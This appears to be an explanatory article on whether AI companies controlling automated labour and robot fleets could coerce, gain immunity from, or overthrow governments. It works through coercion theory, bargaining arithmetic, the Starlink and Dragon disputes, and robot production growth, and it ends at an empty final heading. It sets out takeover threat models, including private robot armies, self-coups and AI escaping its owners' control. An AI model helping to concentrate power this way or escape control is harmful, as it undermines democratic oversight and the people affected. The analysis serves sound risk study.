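# Could AI companies use automated labour and robots to coerce governments?

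## What it would mean for a company to coerce a government

Automated labour is work that AI systems and robots do instead of people, in offices, factories, homes or armed forces. Most public discussion of it is about jobs and wages. A smaller body of writing, mostly by people who study the long-run effects of AI, is about political power. The concern is that if machines did most of the work and fighting, whoever commanded them might be able to force a government to accept their demands.

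In its strongest form, the claim is that a handful of companies could command the machines that grow food, move freight, keep the power stations running and write software, and that the same machines, or others from the same factories, could fight. If a legislature then passed a law the companies disliked, nobody could make them follow it. *The benevolence of the butcher*, an essay on an online forum, imagines about 10,000 owners who trade with one another and abandon everyone else. Strikes would be pointless because nobody would need the strikers' labour, and so would revolts, because a robot army would shoot when ordered to. In the discussion under the essay, its author adds an important premise, that AI stays at or a little below human ability and does what its owners tell it. Far more capable systems might escape their owners' control too, which is a different problem.

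### Influence, coercion, immunity and overthrow

The claim that a company could coerce a government can mean at least four things. To tell them apart, suppose one company's robots unload most of the cargo in a country's ports, and the transport minister orders the company to let inspectors examine its software.

The company could hire lobbyists, or pay for studies that link inspections to job losses. This is ordinary influence, which companies exert every day. It could instead tell the minister that the cranes will stop on Friday unless she withdraws the order. That would be coercion, which means getting someone to act, or to refrain from acting, by threatening harm. A threat to close a plant and move abroad is a borderline case, because it is usually lawful but still threatens harm. If the minister gives in, the company has won on one issue, but the state still governs it in every other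 respect.

Suppose, though, that the ministry drops its next three orders before issuing them, and that tax inspectors and competition lawyers learn to leave the company alone. The company now has lasting immunity from law. Elections continue and ministers keep their offices, so an outsider might not notice any change. The remaining possibility is overthrow, in which the company, or a faction working with it, removes the government and rules in its place.

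Biddle (2020) explains in *Coercion Theory* that coercion always leaves the target a decision, and the target may hold out. Overthrow is different in kind, because an army strong enough to remove a government does not need its consent. A company would therefore need much less strength to coerce ministers than to replace them, but it would also have to deal with ministers who refuse.

### Threats that deter and threats that compel

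Whether they refuse depends partly on whether they believe the threat. A threat is credible if the target expects the other side to carry it out, because that side is able to and has more to gain than lose. The port company could certainly stop its cranes, but it would lose its fees and its executives might go to prison, so the minister has some reason to doubt that they will carry out the threat on Friday.

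The purpose of the threat also matters. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his book *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Schelling separated threats meant to deter someone from starting something from threats meant to compel someone to do something. He coined the word "compellence" for the second kind because English had no good term for it. The side trying to deter sets up its threat and waits for the other side to move first. If the other side never moves, the threat has worked with little effort or loss.

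Compelling is more awkward than deterring, for several reasons that Schelling gives. The side making the threat usually has to begin the harm itself and keep it up until the other gives way, so it must be able to bear the harm too. It has to set a deadline, since otherwise the target can wait forever. It has to say how much is enough, because a demand to "go back" doesn't specify how far. And it has to give a believable assurance that compliance will end the matter. The port company would struggle to give that assurance, because it would still run the cranes after the minister withdrew her order and could return next month with another demand. Compliance is also conspicuous. When a state doesn't attack, outsiders can't tell whether a threat deterred it or it never meant to attack. But a minister who cancels an inspection the day before the cranes are due to stop has visibly submitted, in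 front of voters and every other company.

Governments may be easier to coerce than they seem, because much of the claim concerns companies that want only to be left alone, and such a company may be deterring the government rather than compelling it. The company does as it likes and warns officials not to interfere, and the government must then move first and decide how much harm to risk. In *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, Sechser (2011) discusses a parallel case in which a state has already seized what it wants and warns the previous owner off. He counts the warning as deterrence because the target complies by doing nothing. On this reasoning, a company could defend an immunity it already had more easily than it could extract a new subsidy. It would not have the same advantage in gaining the immunity, because tax bills fall due every year and courts issue orders every day, so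 the company would have to make the first move by refusing to comply.

Schelling also describes a way round the difficulties of compelling, which is to withhold something the other side needs. This is the method closest to a supplier's position. Landlords who want a tenant out seldom use force; turning off the water and electricity works more slowly but is less likely to start a fight. In June 1945, French troops under de Gaulle held the Aosta Valley in northern Italy against Allied plans. President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more supplies until it withdrew, and this worked without either side firing on the other. It worked because the French depended entirely on American supplies. To assess the economic version of the claim, we first need to establish how far a government would ever depend in that way on one supplier of automated labour.

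How often does compelling work? Sechser collected 210 cases between 1918 and 2001 in which one state demanded a change from another and threatened military force. The target complied in full in 87 of them, or 41 per cent. Biddle cites the political scientist Alexander Downes, who reviewed five studies and put the success rate at about 35 per cent. More surprising is what Sechser found about strength:

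| Cases in Sechser's data | Threats | Full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger spent more on its military than the target | 163 | 36.2% |
| Challenger spent less on its military than the target | 47 | 59.6% |
| Challenger mobilised or displayed forces | 162 | 50.0% |
| Challenger made no such display | 48 | 12.5% |

Sechser explains the first pair of figures by arguing that a powerful challenger raises the stakes for the target's reputation, which gives the target more reason to stand firm. Strong states may also make harsher demands, and these simple comparisons cannot separate the two explanations. The data also exclude deterrent threats, so they do not measure how much harder compelling is than deterring. Because every party in the data is a state, they give no success rate for a company, but they are a good reason not to assume that the side with more machines gets its way.

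### What keeps governments in control today

The usual starting point is *Politics as a Vocation* (Weber, 1919), which defines the state as the community that successfully claims "the monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" within a territory. A government has this monopoly when people accept its claim to be the only body in the territory that may use or authorise violence, and it can enforce that claim. Private security guards do not break the monopoly, because they act with the state's permission. A company with armed robots would break it only by using them without that permission or by making the permission meaningless.

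Weber thought that rule depended on a staff that obeys and on control of the material goods that administration and violence require. Pay and honour bind the staff to the ruler, and he thought the fear of losing them was ultimately what kept the staff loyal. He contrasted the modern state with older political orders, in which the staff owned some of the means of rule and a lord had to share power with an aristocracy that could act on its own. The modern state grew as monarchs took the means of war, administration and finance away from such people. An army whose drones ran on a supplier's software would partly return to the older arrangement, with the supplier in the place of the aristocracy.

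Taxes pay for a government's staff and equipment. In *Extreme power concentration*, written for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Hadshar points out that they also give governments a selfish reason to look after their citizens, since healthy and contented people work more productively, pay more tax and are less likely to rebel. If a few AI companies supplied nearly all the revenue, a government would lose this reason to look after everybody else. But the companies could not necessarily refuse to pay. States collect taxes under threat of force, as a commenter on *The benevolence of the butcher* observes, so a large taxpayer can refuse only if it can resist collection or make collection ruinous.

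Companies, governments and armies also depend on cooperation, because at present they all need human labour. People can make an institution fail by leaving it, as *Liberty by Design* notes. Even dictators need supporters to run the state and put down uprisings, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the political and technical shocks that very rapid AI progress might bring, stresses that those supporters can desert. Soldiers can refuse orders, and officials can deliberately work slowly. Most of these checks exist because the work required people, not because anyone designed them.

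Owners also rely on the state. The same commenter argues that almost everything a capitalist has is legal title and the expectation that the police and courts will uphold it, so a company that defied the state would put its owners' property rights at risk. On this view, reliable machines would strengthen formal authority in general, and the government's formal authority over the army and the tax system is at least as good as a shareholder's over a factory. American defence contractors could in theory equip a private army and overthrow the government, but this is not close to feasible. Another participant in the discussion replies that contractors would have to organise a great many people in secret, whereas an AI army would not inform on anyone. That seems right about recruitment, but it doesn't explain how a company would build the factories, buy the parts and test the weapons without anyone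 noticing.

Much of this disagreement is about whether the legal owner of a machine also controls it, which need not be the case. The controlling firm is the company whose instructions and software updates a fleet of AI systems or robots follows, whoever legally owns the machines. A hospital might buy its robots outright, yet they might do nothing useful without the maker's updates. A court can order a transfer of ownership, but the order does not by itself give the new owner the ability to send instructions that the robots will accept.

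### Who the parties are

"The government" and "the company" are shorthand for many actors. A government includes a head of government, a legislature, courts, military commanders and often regional authorities, and they may want different things. A company has shareholders, directors, a chief executive and the few engineers who can change what the machines do. Citizens matter as voters and customers, and also as workers for as long as anyone needs their work. Foreign states may shelter a company or try to get into its systems. Hadshar lists company leaders, heads of state, parts of the military and foreign adversaries among those who might use AI to seize power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* includes the "self-coup", in which people already in office use automated forces to escape the limits on their power.

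So a company might side with one part of a government against another. A president might welcome a company's help against a legislature, and the company might get immunity in return. Hadshar offers an invented scenario in which the line between company and state disappears. A US company called Apex AI gains a lead in 2029, and the government places all American AI development under a council of officials and executives, on which Apex holds three of nine seats. By 2032 AI companies generate most federal tax revenue. The president proposes to block a merger between Apex and a rival, but economic models produced for the council predict collapse if he does, and the proposal fails. This is not coercion in the strict sense, because nobody has threatened anyone, but Apex has gained a good deal of immunity.

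### Where things stand in October 2026

No company is in Apex's position. AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with limited supervision, now do much of the software work at the companies that build them, and a growing share elsewhere. Physical work has changed far less. Robots are common in factories and warehouses, but people still do most of the building, carrying, repairing and nursing. Hadshar notes that it takes 1.5 million people to run Amazon, and that no company earns as much as one per cent of world output. No AI company has a private army. Governments still tax these companies, and police can still arrest their executives.

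### What would have to be true

The claim is therefore about the future, and it holds only if several conditions do. The four outcomes do not all need the same ones. A supplier without a ready substitute might coerce a government on a single issue with no robots that can fight, while a company that meant to overthrow a government by force would need machines able to defeat or paralyse its army. In the full version of the claim the conditions are these:

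1. Control of automated production gives a company real bargaining power, because the government cannot replace its machines before the loss becomes intolerable.
2. Robots become very numerous, and one company, or a few acting together, controls a large share of them.
3. The company can turn enough of those robots into a fighting force to match an army.
4. The machines follow the company even against the government, with no soldier or operator in a position to refuse.
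5. Failing an army, the company can threaten people directly through the robots and essential services in their homes.
6. The government does not stop the private force, or the dependence, while it is still small enough to stop.
7. Once the company defies it, the government cannot compel obedience through the courts, by arresting executives or by seizing data centres and factories.

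## How control of automated production turns into bargaining power

Businesses had power over governments long before automation. In *Politics and Markets* (1977), the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that business holds a "privileged position" in market democracies. Governments need jobs, investment and growth to stay in office, but they can't order private companies to provide them, so they must offer inducements. Officials therefore consider what business wants even when nobody lobbies or threatens them. If a new tax makes investment less attractive, thousands of companies each invest a little less for ordinary commercial reasons, unemployment rises and voters blame the government.

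Leverage from falling investment works over months or years, and no single company can offer a minister a deal because the companies are mostly rivals. A firm that controlled machines doing a large share of a country's work could stop them on a chosen day, make a demand and restart them once the demand was met. But that firm would also be easier to punish than many companies investing less, because the government could arrest its executives, freeze its bank accounts or seize its buildings.

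### What changes when the workers are gone

At present, many people have to carry out an order to stop production. If the owner of a power company told its engineers to black out a city for political reasons, some would refuse and others would probably tell the press. If the state then took over the plant, most of the staff would keep working under the new management. An automated plant has few or no such staff, so to keep it running, the government needs either the controlling firm's cooperation or a way to operate the plant without the firm.

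Workers lose their own leverage at the same time. The blogger L Rudolf L argues in *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (2024) that a state has to heed strikers only while its power depends on them. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can.) The economist Carvalho argues in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025) that the AI sector would hold the leverage instead, and could launch the equivalent of "national strikes" against whole countries. A company could start such a strike with one instruction, without needing thousands of workers to agree and then go without pay, although it would lose revenue during the strike.

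A workforce can also protect a company from nationalisation. In *War by Other Means*, Severini (2026) argues that governments would gain little by nationalising a leading technology firm, since its value lies in its ability to innovate quickly and many of its staff would leave for a rival. That seems right for companies as they are now, but the protection weakens as automation advances. Full automation would remove the employees who could keep production going against the company's orders, but it would also remove those whose resignation would ruin the company for a new owner. The gain from nationalisation would then depend on whether the new owner could get the machines to obey.

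### From replaced workers to dependent governments

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) describe how a country might reach this position without anyone planning it. They imagine an AI system that does any junior employee's tasks 20 per cent faster and 10 per cent better, for $10,000 a year. Most companies would first stop hiring at entry level, then lay off junior staff in the next recession, and replace more senior staff as the systems improved. Companies that held back would lose business to competitors that automated. Drago and Laine concede that regulation, unions and sceptical managers could slow this, and they expect robots to arrive later than capable software. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also lists economic concentration among the ways AI could concentrate power.

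A business that has let its staff go and rebuilt its operations around one supplier's AI faces what economists call a hold-up problem. The supplier can raise its price, and the customer must pay or go back to something worse. Carvalho thinks AI companies could capture much of their customers' profit this way, particularly if there were only a few leading suppliers and they acted together. He also expects governments to make concentration worse by exempting AI developers from planning, energy and data rules and helping to finance them, in order to stay ahead of rival countries. The developers could then buy energy suppliers, chip makers and other businesses more cheaply than anyone else.

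Income tax revenue would fall along with employment, just as more people needed welfare payments. Carvalho expects the government to strike a deal with the AI sector that shifts taxation towards companies and capital. In return, the sector would gain considerable influence over public spending. This would be a large change, since corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of the revenue of the average state in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in 2022, according to Drago and Laine. By comparison, oil provides about 30 per cent of state revenue in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia.

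Drago and Laine base their main argument on the oil states. Economists call the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies the "resource curse". One explanation is the weakened incentive that Hadshar fears from AI revenue, since a government living off oil doesn't need its people's taxes. Drago and Laine also expect AI to have this effect, which they call the intelligence curse. They think it would be stronger than the resource curse, because oil runs out and still takes workers to pump.

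Not all oil states fit the pattern. Drago and Laine themselves quote research by the political scientists Eibl and Hertog that compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both earned slightly more than $8,000 a head from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under a single autocrat since the 1970s. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers spend on welfare when they see a threat to their survival in power. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, names Oman and Saudi Arabia among the countries whose citizens mostly live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with the Omani figures. Norway avoided the resource curse, but it was a stable democracy with a capable civil service before it found oil.

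Others doubt that mass unemployment will come. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), a survey of opinion, reports the common view that AI will create more jobs than it eliminates, as earlier automation did. Carvalho answers that earlier machines took over physical work, so people could move to work that needed thought, but AI may leave them no other work to move to.

Even if the intelligence curse is real, it mainly concerns the relationship between governments and citizens. Oil money usually makes a ruler stronger, because the ruler controls the wells. A company could coerce the ruler only if it could shut the wells and the ruler could not reopen them. The curse could still weaken a government's bargaining position, because a government that had neglected its people for years could expect less help from them in a fight with its main supplier.

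### When would a government give way?

A simple test shows what such a fight would depend on. A government that cares only about cost gives way if

p × L × D > C

where p is the chance that the company carries out its threat if the government refuses, L is the loss for each day of the stoppage, D is the switching time in days, and C is the cost of conceding. Switching time is how long a customer or government needs to replace one supplier of automated labour with another. It includes finding a substitute with spare capacity, connecting it to existing systems and checking that it works safely.

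Suppose a future company's machines produce 20 per cent of output in an economy worth $30 trillion a year. That is $6 trillion a year, or about $16 billion a day. A stoppage would cost about $49 billion if the government could replace the company in 3 days, and about $1.5 trillion if it needed 90 days. Now suppose the company wants an exemption from the law that would cost the public $100 billion.

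| Switching time | Total loss if the company stops | Conceding is cheaper if the chance of a stoppage is above |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | $49 billion | never |
| 30 days | $493 billion | 20% |
| 90 days | $1.48 trillion | 7% |

If switching takes 3 days, the government should refuse even if it is certain that the company will stop production. If switching takes 90 days, it should refuse only if it is at least 93 per cent sure that the company is bluffing, even though the company has the same machines and share of output. Dividing the supply also helps the government. If four independent companies each produced 5 per cent, a 90-day stoppage by one of them would cost about $370 billion instead of $1.5 trillion.

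The test leaves out how losses change during a stoppage. A country can live off its stocks of food and fuel for a few days, so the loss may be small on the first day and far above the average on the thirtieth. If substitutes arrived steadily over the 90 days instead of all at the end, the total loss would be roughly half as large. Market value is also a poor guide to harm, because electricity is a small part of national income but almost everything else stops without it.

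The cost of conceding, C, is the hardest quantity to estimate. The company can make another demand, as Schelling's account of compelling threats implies, so a government that gives up $100 billion this year may be agreeing to do so every year. If it expects ten such demands, C is nearer $1 trillion and even the 90-day case becomes a close decision. But a government might sensibly concede once and use the time to find other suppliers.

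### What the company stands to lose

The company also loses by stopping production. Suppose it collects a quarter of what its machines produce, or about $4 billion a day. A 90-day stoppage would cost it $370 billion in revenue, and many customers would never come back. It would also risk seizure. States and revolutionaries have taken capital by force before. *How much of their original capital did the French nobility retain*, a post on an online forum, discusses nobles who lost theirs in the French Revolution. If the company is worth $10 trillion and the stoppage creates a 5 per cent chance that the state takes it over without compensation, the expected loss is another $500 billion. The total is $870 billion, far more than the gain from an exemption worth $100 billion.

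So the long switching time that makes a stoppage frightening for the government also makes it ruinous for the company. This should lower p, but perhaps not enough for the government to dismiss the threat. A minister who thinks the company is probably bluffing may still not be 93 per cent sure of it, especially if the chief executive is angry or wants to make an example of this government to warn others. The company could also show that it was serious, with little harm to itself, by starting with a stoppage in one region for one day.

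The company could cut its risk by acting less openly. Carvalho warns that people and organisations out of favour with the AI sector might find it hard to prove that someone had handicapped their AI systems. In the example, even a 1 per cent slowdown would cost the country about $160 million a day. But a less obvious slowdown is harder to use as a threat, because the government has to know who is causing the harm and what would end it. Once the government knows that, it can probably use the same information to take legal action against the company.

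A foreign government is in a much weaker position. If a country with an economy of $300 billion had the same 20 per cent dependence, ninety days without the machines would cost it about $15 billion. The company would lose less than $4 billion, perhaps 1 per cent of what it earns in its home market over the same period. If the data centres and executives are abroad, the country also has little to seize. Carvalho expects the United States to gain considerable leverage over its allies in this way. But the home government might then decide whether the machines stop, in which case part of the company's leverage would pass to that government.

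### Starlink in Ukraine and the Dragon threat

Two recent disputes involving Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, SpaceX, give some idea of how dependence on one supplier works, though neither involved automated labour. Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet network, became essential to Ukrainian communications and drones soon after Russia's invasion in 2022. Severini cites Musk's denial of Starlink off Crimea as a case of a supplier acting on its disagreement with a state, but the facts are disputed.

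Walter Isaacson wrote in his biography *Elon Musk* (2023) that Musk had told engineers to switch off Starlink coverage near Crimea during a Ukrainian drone attack on the Russian fleet. Musk replied that coverage there had never been on, and that he had refused an urgent Ukrainian request to activate it because he did not want SpaceX to be complicit in a major escalation. Isaacson accepted the correction. In July 2025 Reuters reported a separate incident, citing three people familiar with the matter. They said Musk had ordered a cut in coverage in late September 2022 in areas including Kherson, where Ukrainian troops were advancing, and that units had lost contact. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

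By all of these accounts, Musk asked Ukraine for nothing in return. He limited what a customer could do in a war, which is considerable power for a private person, but he did not coerce anyone in the strict sense. SpaceX came closer to bargaining in October 2022, when CNN reported that it had asked the Pentagon to take over paying for its service in Ukraine. Musk publicly dropped the request within days, but by June 2023 the Pentagon had a contract with SpaceX to provide the service. The switching time was long because no other network could offer a comparable service at that scale. In March 2025 Musk wrote that Ukraine's front line would collapse if he turned Starlink off, but added that he would never do so or use it as a bargaining chip.

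In the Dragon case, SpaceX's dispute was with its own government. On 5 June 2025, during a public quarrel with Elon Musk, President Trump suggested that cancelling Musk's government contracts would be an easy way to save money. Musk replied on X, his social network, that SpaceX would begin decommissioning its Dragon spacecraft immediately. Dragon was then the only American craft regularly taking astronauts to the International Space Station. Boeing's Starliner had returned from its first crewed test flight without its crew, and the remaining option was to buy seats from Russia. Musk withdrew the threat within hours, after a stranger on X advised him to cool off.

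It is unclear whether he ever meant it. Trump did not cancel the contracts, but he might have kept them even without the threat. *The Wall Street Journal* later reported that the administration had reviewed SpaceX's contracts and found most of them too important to cancel. Each side depended on the other, and for the moment neither could carry out its threat without doing itself too much harm. But *The Washington Post* reported that officials at NASA and the Pentagon had responded by urging SpaceX's rivals to speed up work on their own rockets and spacecraft. A supplier that makes a threat like this gives its customer a reason to shorten the switching time, even if it withdraws the threat the same evening.

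Suppliers may do better by asking for money. Severini describes how SpaceX and the Pentagon haggled, in the middle of this year's war with Iran, over which Starlink subscription the military needed to control its drones, and the cost of each drone doubled. He also explains that military software takes a long time to replace, and is difficult to replace or customise without its developers. Project Maven, a planning and targeting system, grew from a $70 million contract into a $1.5 billion programme, with Palantir doing nearly $800 million of the work. The armed forces kept using Anthropic's Claude in strikes on Iran even while the Pentagon was in dispute with the company.

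### How concentrated the supply is in 2026

Automated production would give AI companies bargaining power on the scale of the example only if one company, or a few acting together, supplied a large part of the economy. No AI company is close to that. *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion* (Reuters, 2026) cites a source for that annual rate at the end of July. *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion* (The Business Times, 2026) gives OpenAI's rate in August, and a later report from unnamed sources put it near $70 billion. Even if all this money came from American customers, the two companies' combined revenue would equal less than half of one per cent of a $30 trillion economy. Revenue understates how much an economy depends on a supplier, as it does with electricity, but it would have to understate that dependence enormously for the true figure to reach 20 per cent.

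Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026 (*Tom's Hardware*, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion*). That is about a tenth of the roughly $7 trillion that the US federal government spent in the 2025 fiscal year. The comparison makes the companies look more powerful than they are, because they compete with each other, build in many countries and can't tax anyone.

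There is also no single supplier. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI all sell advanced models in the United States, and several Chinese companies publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Open-weight models matter to the bargaining test because their developers can't switch off copies that customers run on their own computers. They are weaker than the best closed models. On an index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the top closed model scored 58 in September 2026, and Xiaomi claimed 46.3 for its best open-weight model. A gap in points doesn't translate directly into months, but in 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were about three months behind on average.

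If the difference stays small, Carvalho thinks the leading companies would lose the power to coerce by denying service. He calls this the "no AI moat" case and considered it more likely after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable open model. But he lists several ways market power could survive. Running advanced AI may take vast computing power even if the model is free, governments may restrict open models for security reasons, and control may move to the companies that build popular applications on the models. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) add in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* that open models will do little to spread power if the best closed models keep their lead.

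A lead of a few months could also matter more than it does now. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives an example of two countries whose economies grow at an accelerating rate. If one economy's size at time t is e^(t²), and the other is one unit of time ahead on the same path, the leader is about 20 times larger at t = 1 and about 150 times larger at t = 2, although its lead in time has not changed. If AI companies grew like this, a rival three months behind might be no substitute for the leader. So far nothing suggests that their share of the economy is growing this way.

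Readers of *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* raised other doubts about whether concentration would last. One pointed out that big companies don't reliably beat upstarts today, citing Google, which invented the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and had more data, chips and money than its rivals, but was then behind OpenAI and Anthropic. L Rudolf L's essay had already argued that this would change once money could buy superhuman labour. Another reader expected power to move to whoever owned the next bottleneck in production. This objection seems stronger, since one company in Taiwan makes 92 per cent of the most advanced processors, according to Carvalho.

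## How fast a privately controlled robot fleet could grow

The company in the bargaining example, whose machines produce a fifth of a country's output, would need a great many robots, because much of that output comes from physical work. A developer can copy an AI model in seconds, but factories have to build each robot. How soon a company could control a large fleet therefore depends on the starting number of robots and how quickly factories can build more.

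### How many robots there are

Factories had about 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025, 9 per cent more than a year earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). Most are arms fixed to a factory floor, repeating movements that an engineer programmed, so it means little that they outnumber the roughly 1.3 million people on active duty in the US armed forces by nearly four to one. Businesses also bought almost 250,000 service robots in 2025, nearly half of them for moving goods, according to a separate count by the International Federation of Robotics (2026).

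Humanoid robots would be the easiest to move from one job to another, because their roughly human shape could in principle let them use buildings and tools designed for people. They are still rare. Estimates of 2025 sales range from 7,000 to 16,000, partly because analysts count different things. The federation's figure of 7,000, reported in The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*, leaves out consumer and military models. The market research firm Omdia counted more than 13,000, according to Fortune (2026). Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated about 16,000 in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI.

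Shipments have since risen steeply. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports more than 22,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, about four times as many as a year before. Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026). Omdia's total for 2025 and Counterpoint's for the first half of 2026 add up to about 35,000 humanoids worldwide, not counting a much smaller number shipped earlier.

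Few of them do productive work. Counterpoint found that more than 60 per cent of the humanoids shipped in early 2026 went into entertainment, research or the production of training data. Manufacturing took 13 per cent and warehouses and logistics 5 per cent, together about 4,000 robots. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) puts industrial and commercial uses above 70 per cent, but that may well include robots rented out to dance at shop openings. Carmakers were among the earliest buyers, but Susanne Bieller, the federation's secretary general, says they have fewer than a hundred in any plant and often fewer than ten.

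Households have far more robots, but much simpler ones. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 33 million wheeled robots in 2025, mostly vacuum cleaners. Driverless cars are more capable but much scarcer. A December 2025 software recall by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, covered about 3,000 vehicles.

### Who makes the humanoids

Chinese companies shipped more than 97 per cent of humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, according to Smart Analytics Global. The table shows Omdia's market shares for 2025 (Robotics and Automation News, 2026) and Counterpoint's for early 2026. Counterpoint's figures cover only the five largest makers.

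| Maker | Country | Share in 2025 | Share in first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | China | 39% | 43% |
| Unitree | China | 32% | 31% |
| UBTECH | China | 7% | 4% |
| Leju Robotics | China | 4% | 3% |
| Galbot | China | not listed | 5% |
| Figure AI | United States | 2% | not listed |
| Agility Robotics | United States | 1% | not listed |
| Tesla | United States | 1% | not listed |

The three American companies together shipped about 520 humanoids in 2025. Their targets are much larger. Tesla planned to make 5,000 of its Optimus robots in 2025 and at least 50,000 in 2026, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype*. Judging by the share Omdia gives it, Tesla shipped roughly 130 in 2025, though it may have built others for its own use. Agility says its factory can build more than 10,000 robots a year, but Denain and Rivière estimate that it builds between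 150 and 500.

Independent forecasts have been closer, with errors in both directions. Bank of America predicted 18,000 humanoid shipments for 2025, which was somewhat too high. Morgan Stanley expected Chinese companies to sell about 28,000 in 2026, and they seem to have sold about 20,000 in the first six months.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not mass-produce robots. Tesla comes closest to being a combined AI and robot company, because Musk also runs xAI. But an AI company could control robots it didn't build by supplying their software. In January 2026 Google DeepMind agreed to provide AI models for Atlas, the humanoid made by Boston Dynamics. If several manufacturers depended on the same AI supplier, market shares like those in the table would understate how concentrated control was.

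### The arithmetic of doubling

If a stock of robots keeps doubling in a fixed time, its size after t years is

N(t) = N0 × 2^(t/T)

where N0 is the number at the start and T is the doubling time in years. To find how long growth to some larger number N takes, we count the doublings, which is log2(N/N0), and multiply by T. A hundredfold rise takes about 6.6 doublings, because 2 multiplied by itself 6.6 times is about 100. That means 6.6 years if the stock doubles every year and 3.3 years if it doubles every six months.

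The size of the US active-duty force gives a convenient target, though one robot may be worth much more or much less than one soldier. Starting from today's humanoids, a fleet would reach 1.3 million after these periods:

| Starting fleet | Doublings needed | T = 6 months | T = 1 year | T = 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35,000 (all makers since January 2025) | 5.2 | 2.6 years | 5.2 years | 10.4 years |
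| 15,000 (AgiBot since January 2025) | 6.4 | 3.2 years | 6.4 years | 12.9 years |
| 520 (Figure, Agility and Tesla in 2025) | 11.3 | 5.6 years | 11.3 years | 22.6 years |

The starting number of robots matters less than the doubling time, and nobody knows what the doubling time will be. AgiBot has nearly 30 times as many robots as the three American companies shipped in 2025, but if the number doubles every six months, that is a lead of less than two and a half years.

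Humanoid output has recently doubled about every six months. Denain and Rivière warn against relying on this trend, because going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million. Output of more established machines has been doubling more slowly, every 10 months for four-legged robots, every 2.7 years for drones and about every 8 years for robotic arms. Market forecasters expect growth in humanoid output to slow too. Smart Analytics Global projects 60,000 shipments in 2026 and 500,000 in 2030, which implies a doubling time of about 16 months. Bank of America forecasts a rise from 90,000 to 1.2 million over the same period, which implies about 13 months.

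The formula also leaves out wear. If factories make 500,000 robots a year and each lasts three years, the fleet levels off at 1.5 million, because every new robot then replaces an old one. Output must keep doubling for the fleet to keep doubling.

### Robots that build robots

All the doubling times so far come from an industry that relies on human labour. A company that wants to double its output has to hire more people, build another factory and find suppliers who can expand too. If robots could do all of this work, each batch would add to the workforce that makes the next one. Suppose 1,000 robots, with their machine tools and factory space, could make another 1,000 robots and the same amount of tools and space within a year. The stock would double every year for as long as materials and energy lasted. But if people still had to make the gears, the number of robots could grow only as fast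 as the supply of gears.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimated that if a whole economy worked like this, with machines in place of workers, its physical output would double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. He used the US government's 2017 input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and John von Neumann's method for finding the fastest rate at which industries linked in this way can expand. Today's economy grows far more slowly, mainly because people consume about four-fifths of its output and extra factories would have nobody to staff them. An automated economy that reinvested only half its output would still double every 20 months.

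Binder's estimate is cautious in some respects, because it leaves out new technology and the savings from producing at larger scale. But it also makes a large assumption, that AI can do people's mental work and control machines as competently as they do. Even then, growth would start slowly, with electricity generation taking about four years to double for the first time. If a few tasks still needed people, he thinks this would limit growth less than one might expect. If people were needed for one task in 20, output could grow twentyfold before workers ran short, because everyone displaced from the other 19 tasks could move to that one.

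His yearly doubling applies to an economy in which mines, steelworks, chip factories and power stations all grow together. A single company could match it only if it owned all of these or its suppliers expanded just as fast. So a private fleet growing that fast would need many other businesses to cooperate and at least one government to allow the construction.

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), an essay for the research group Forethought, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar give a similar rate. They expect AI to begin by directing human workers, which might raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers, and the whole system could copy itself about once a year using existing physical technology. Later, machines that assemble things atom by atom might double in days or weeks. In the Forethought podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson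 and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doubling and the natural resources that might limit it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster behind the scenario *AI 2027*, suggests an even higher upper limit. He told Rodriguez, a podcast host, that grass doubles every few weeks and algae every few hours, so a robot economy could in principle double as quickly. These examples show that such speeds are physically possible. But grass needs only sunlight, water and a little soil, while a robot needs magnets, gears and chips, and nobody has a design for a machine that can make all of these from raw materials in a few weeks. The estimate of yearly doubling is better supported because it starts from machinery that already exists.

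### Could car factories make a billion robots?

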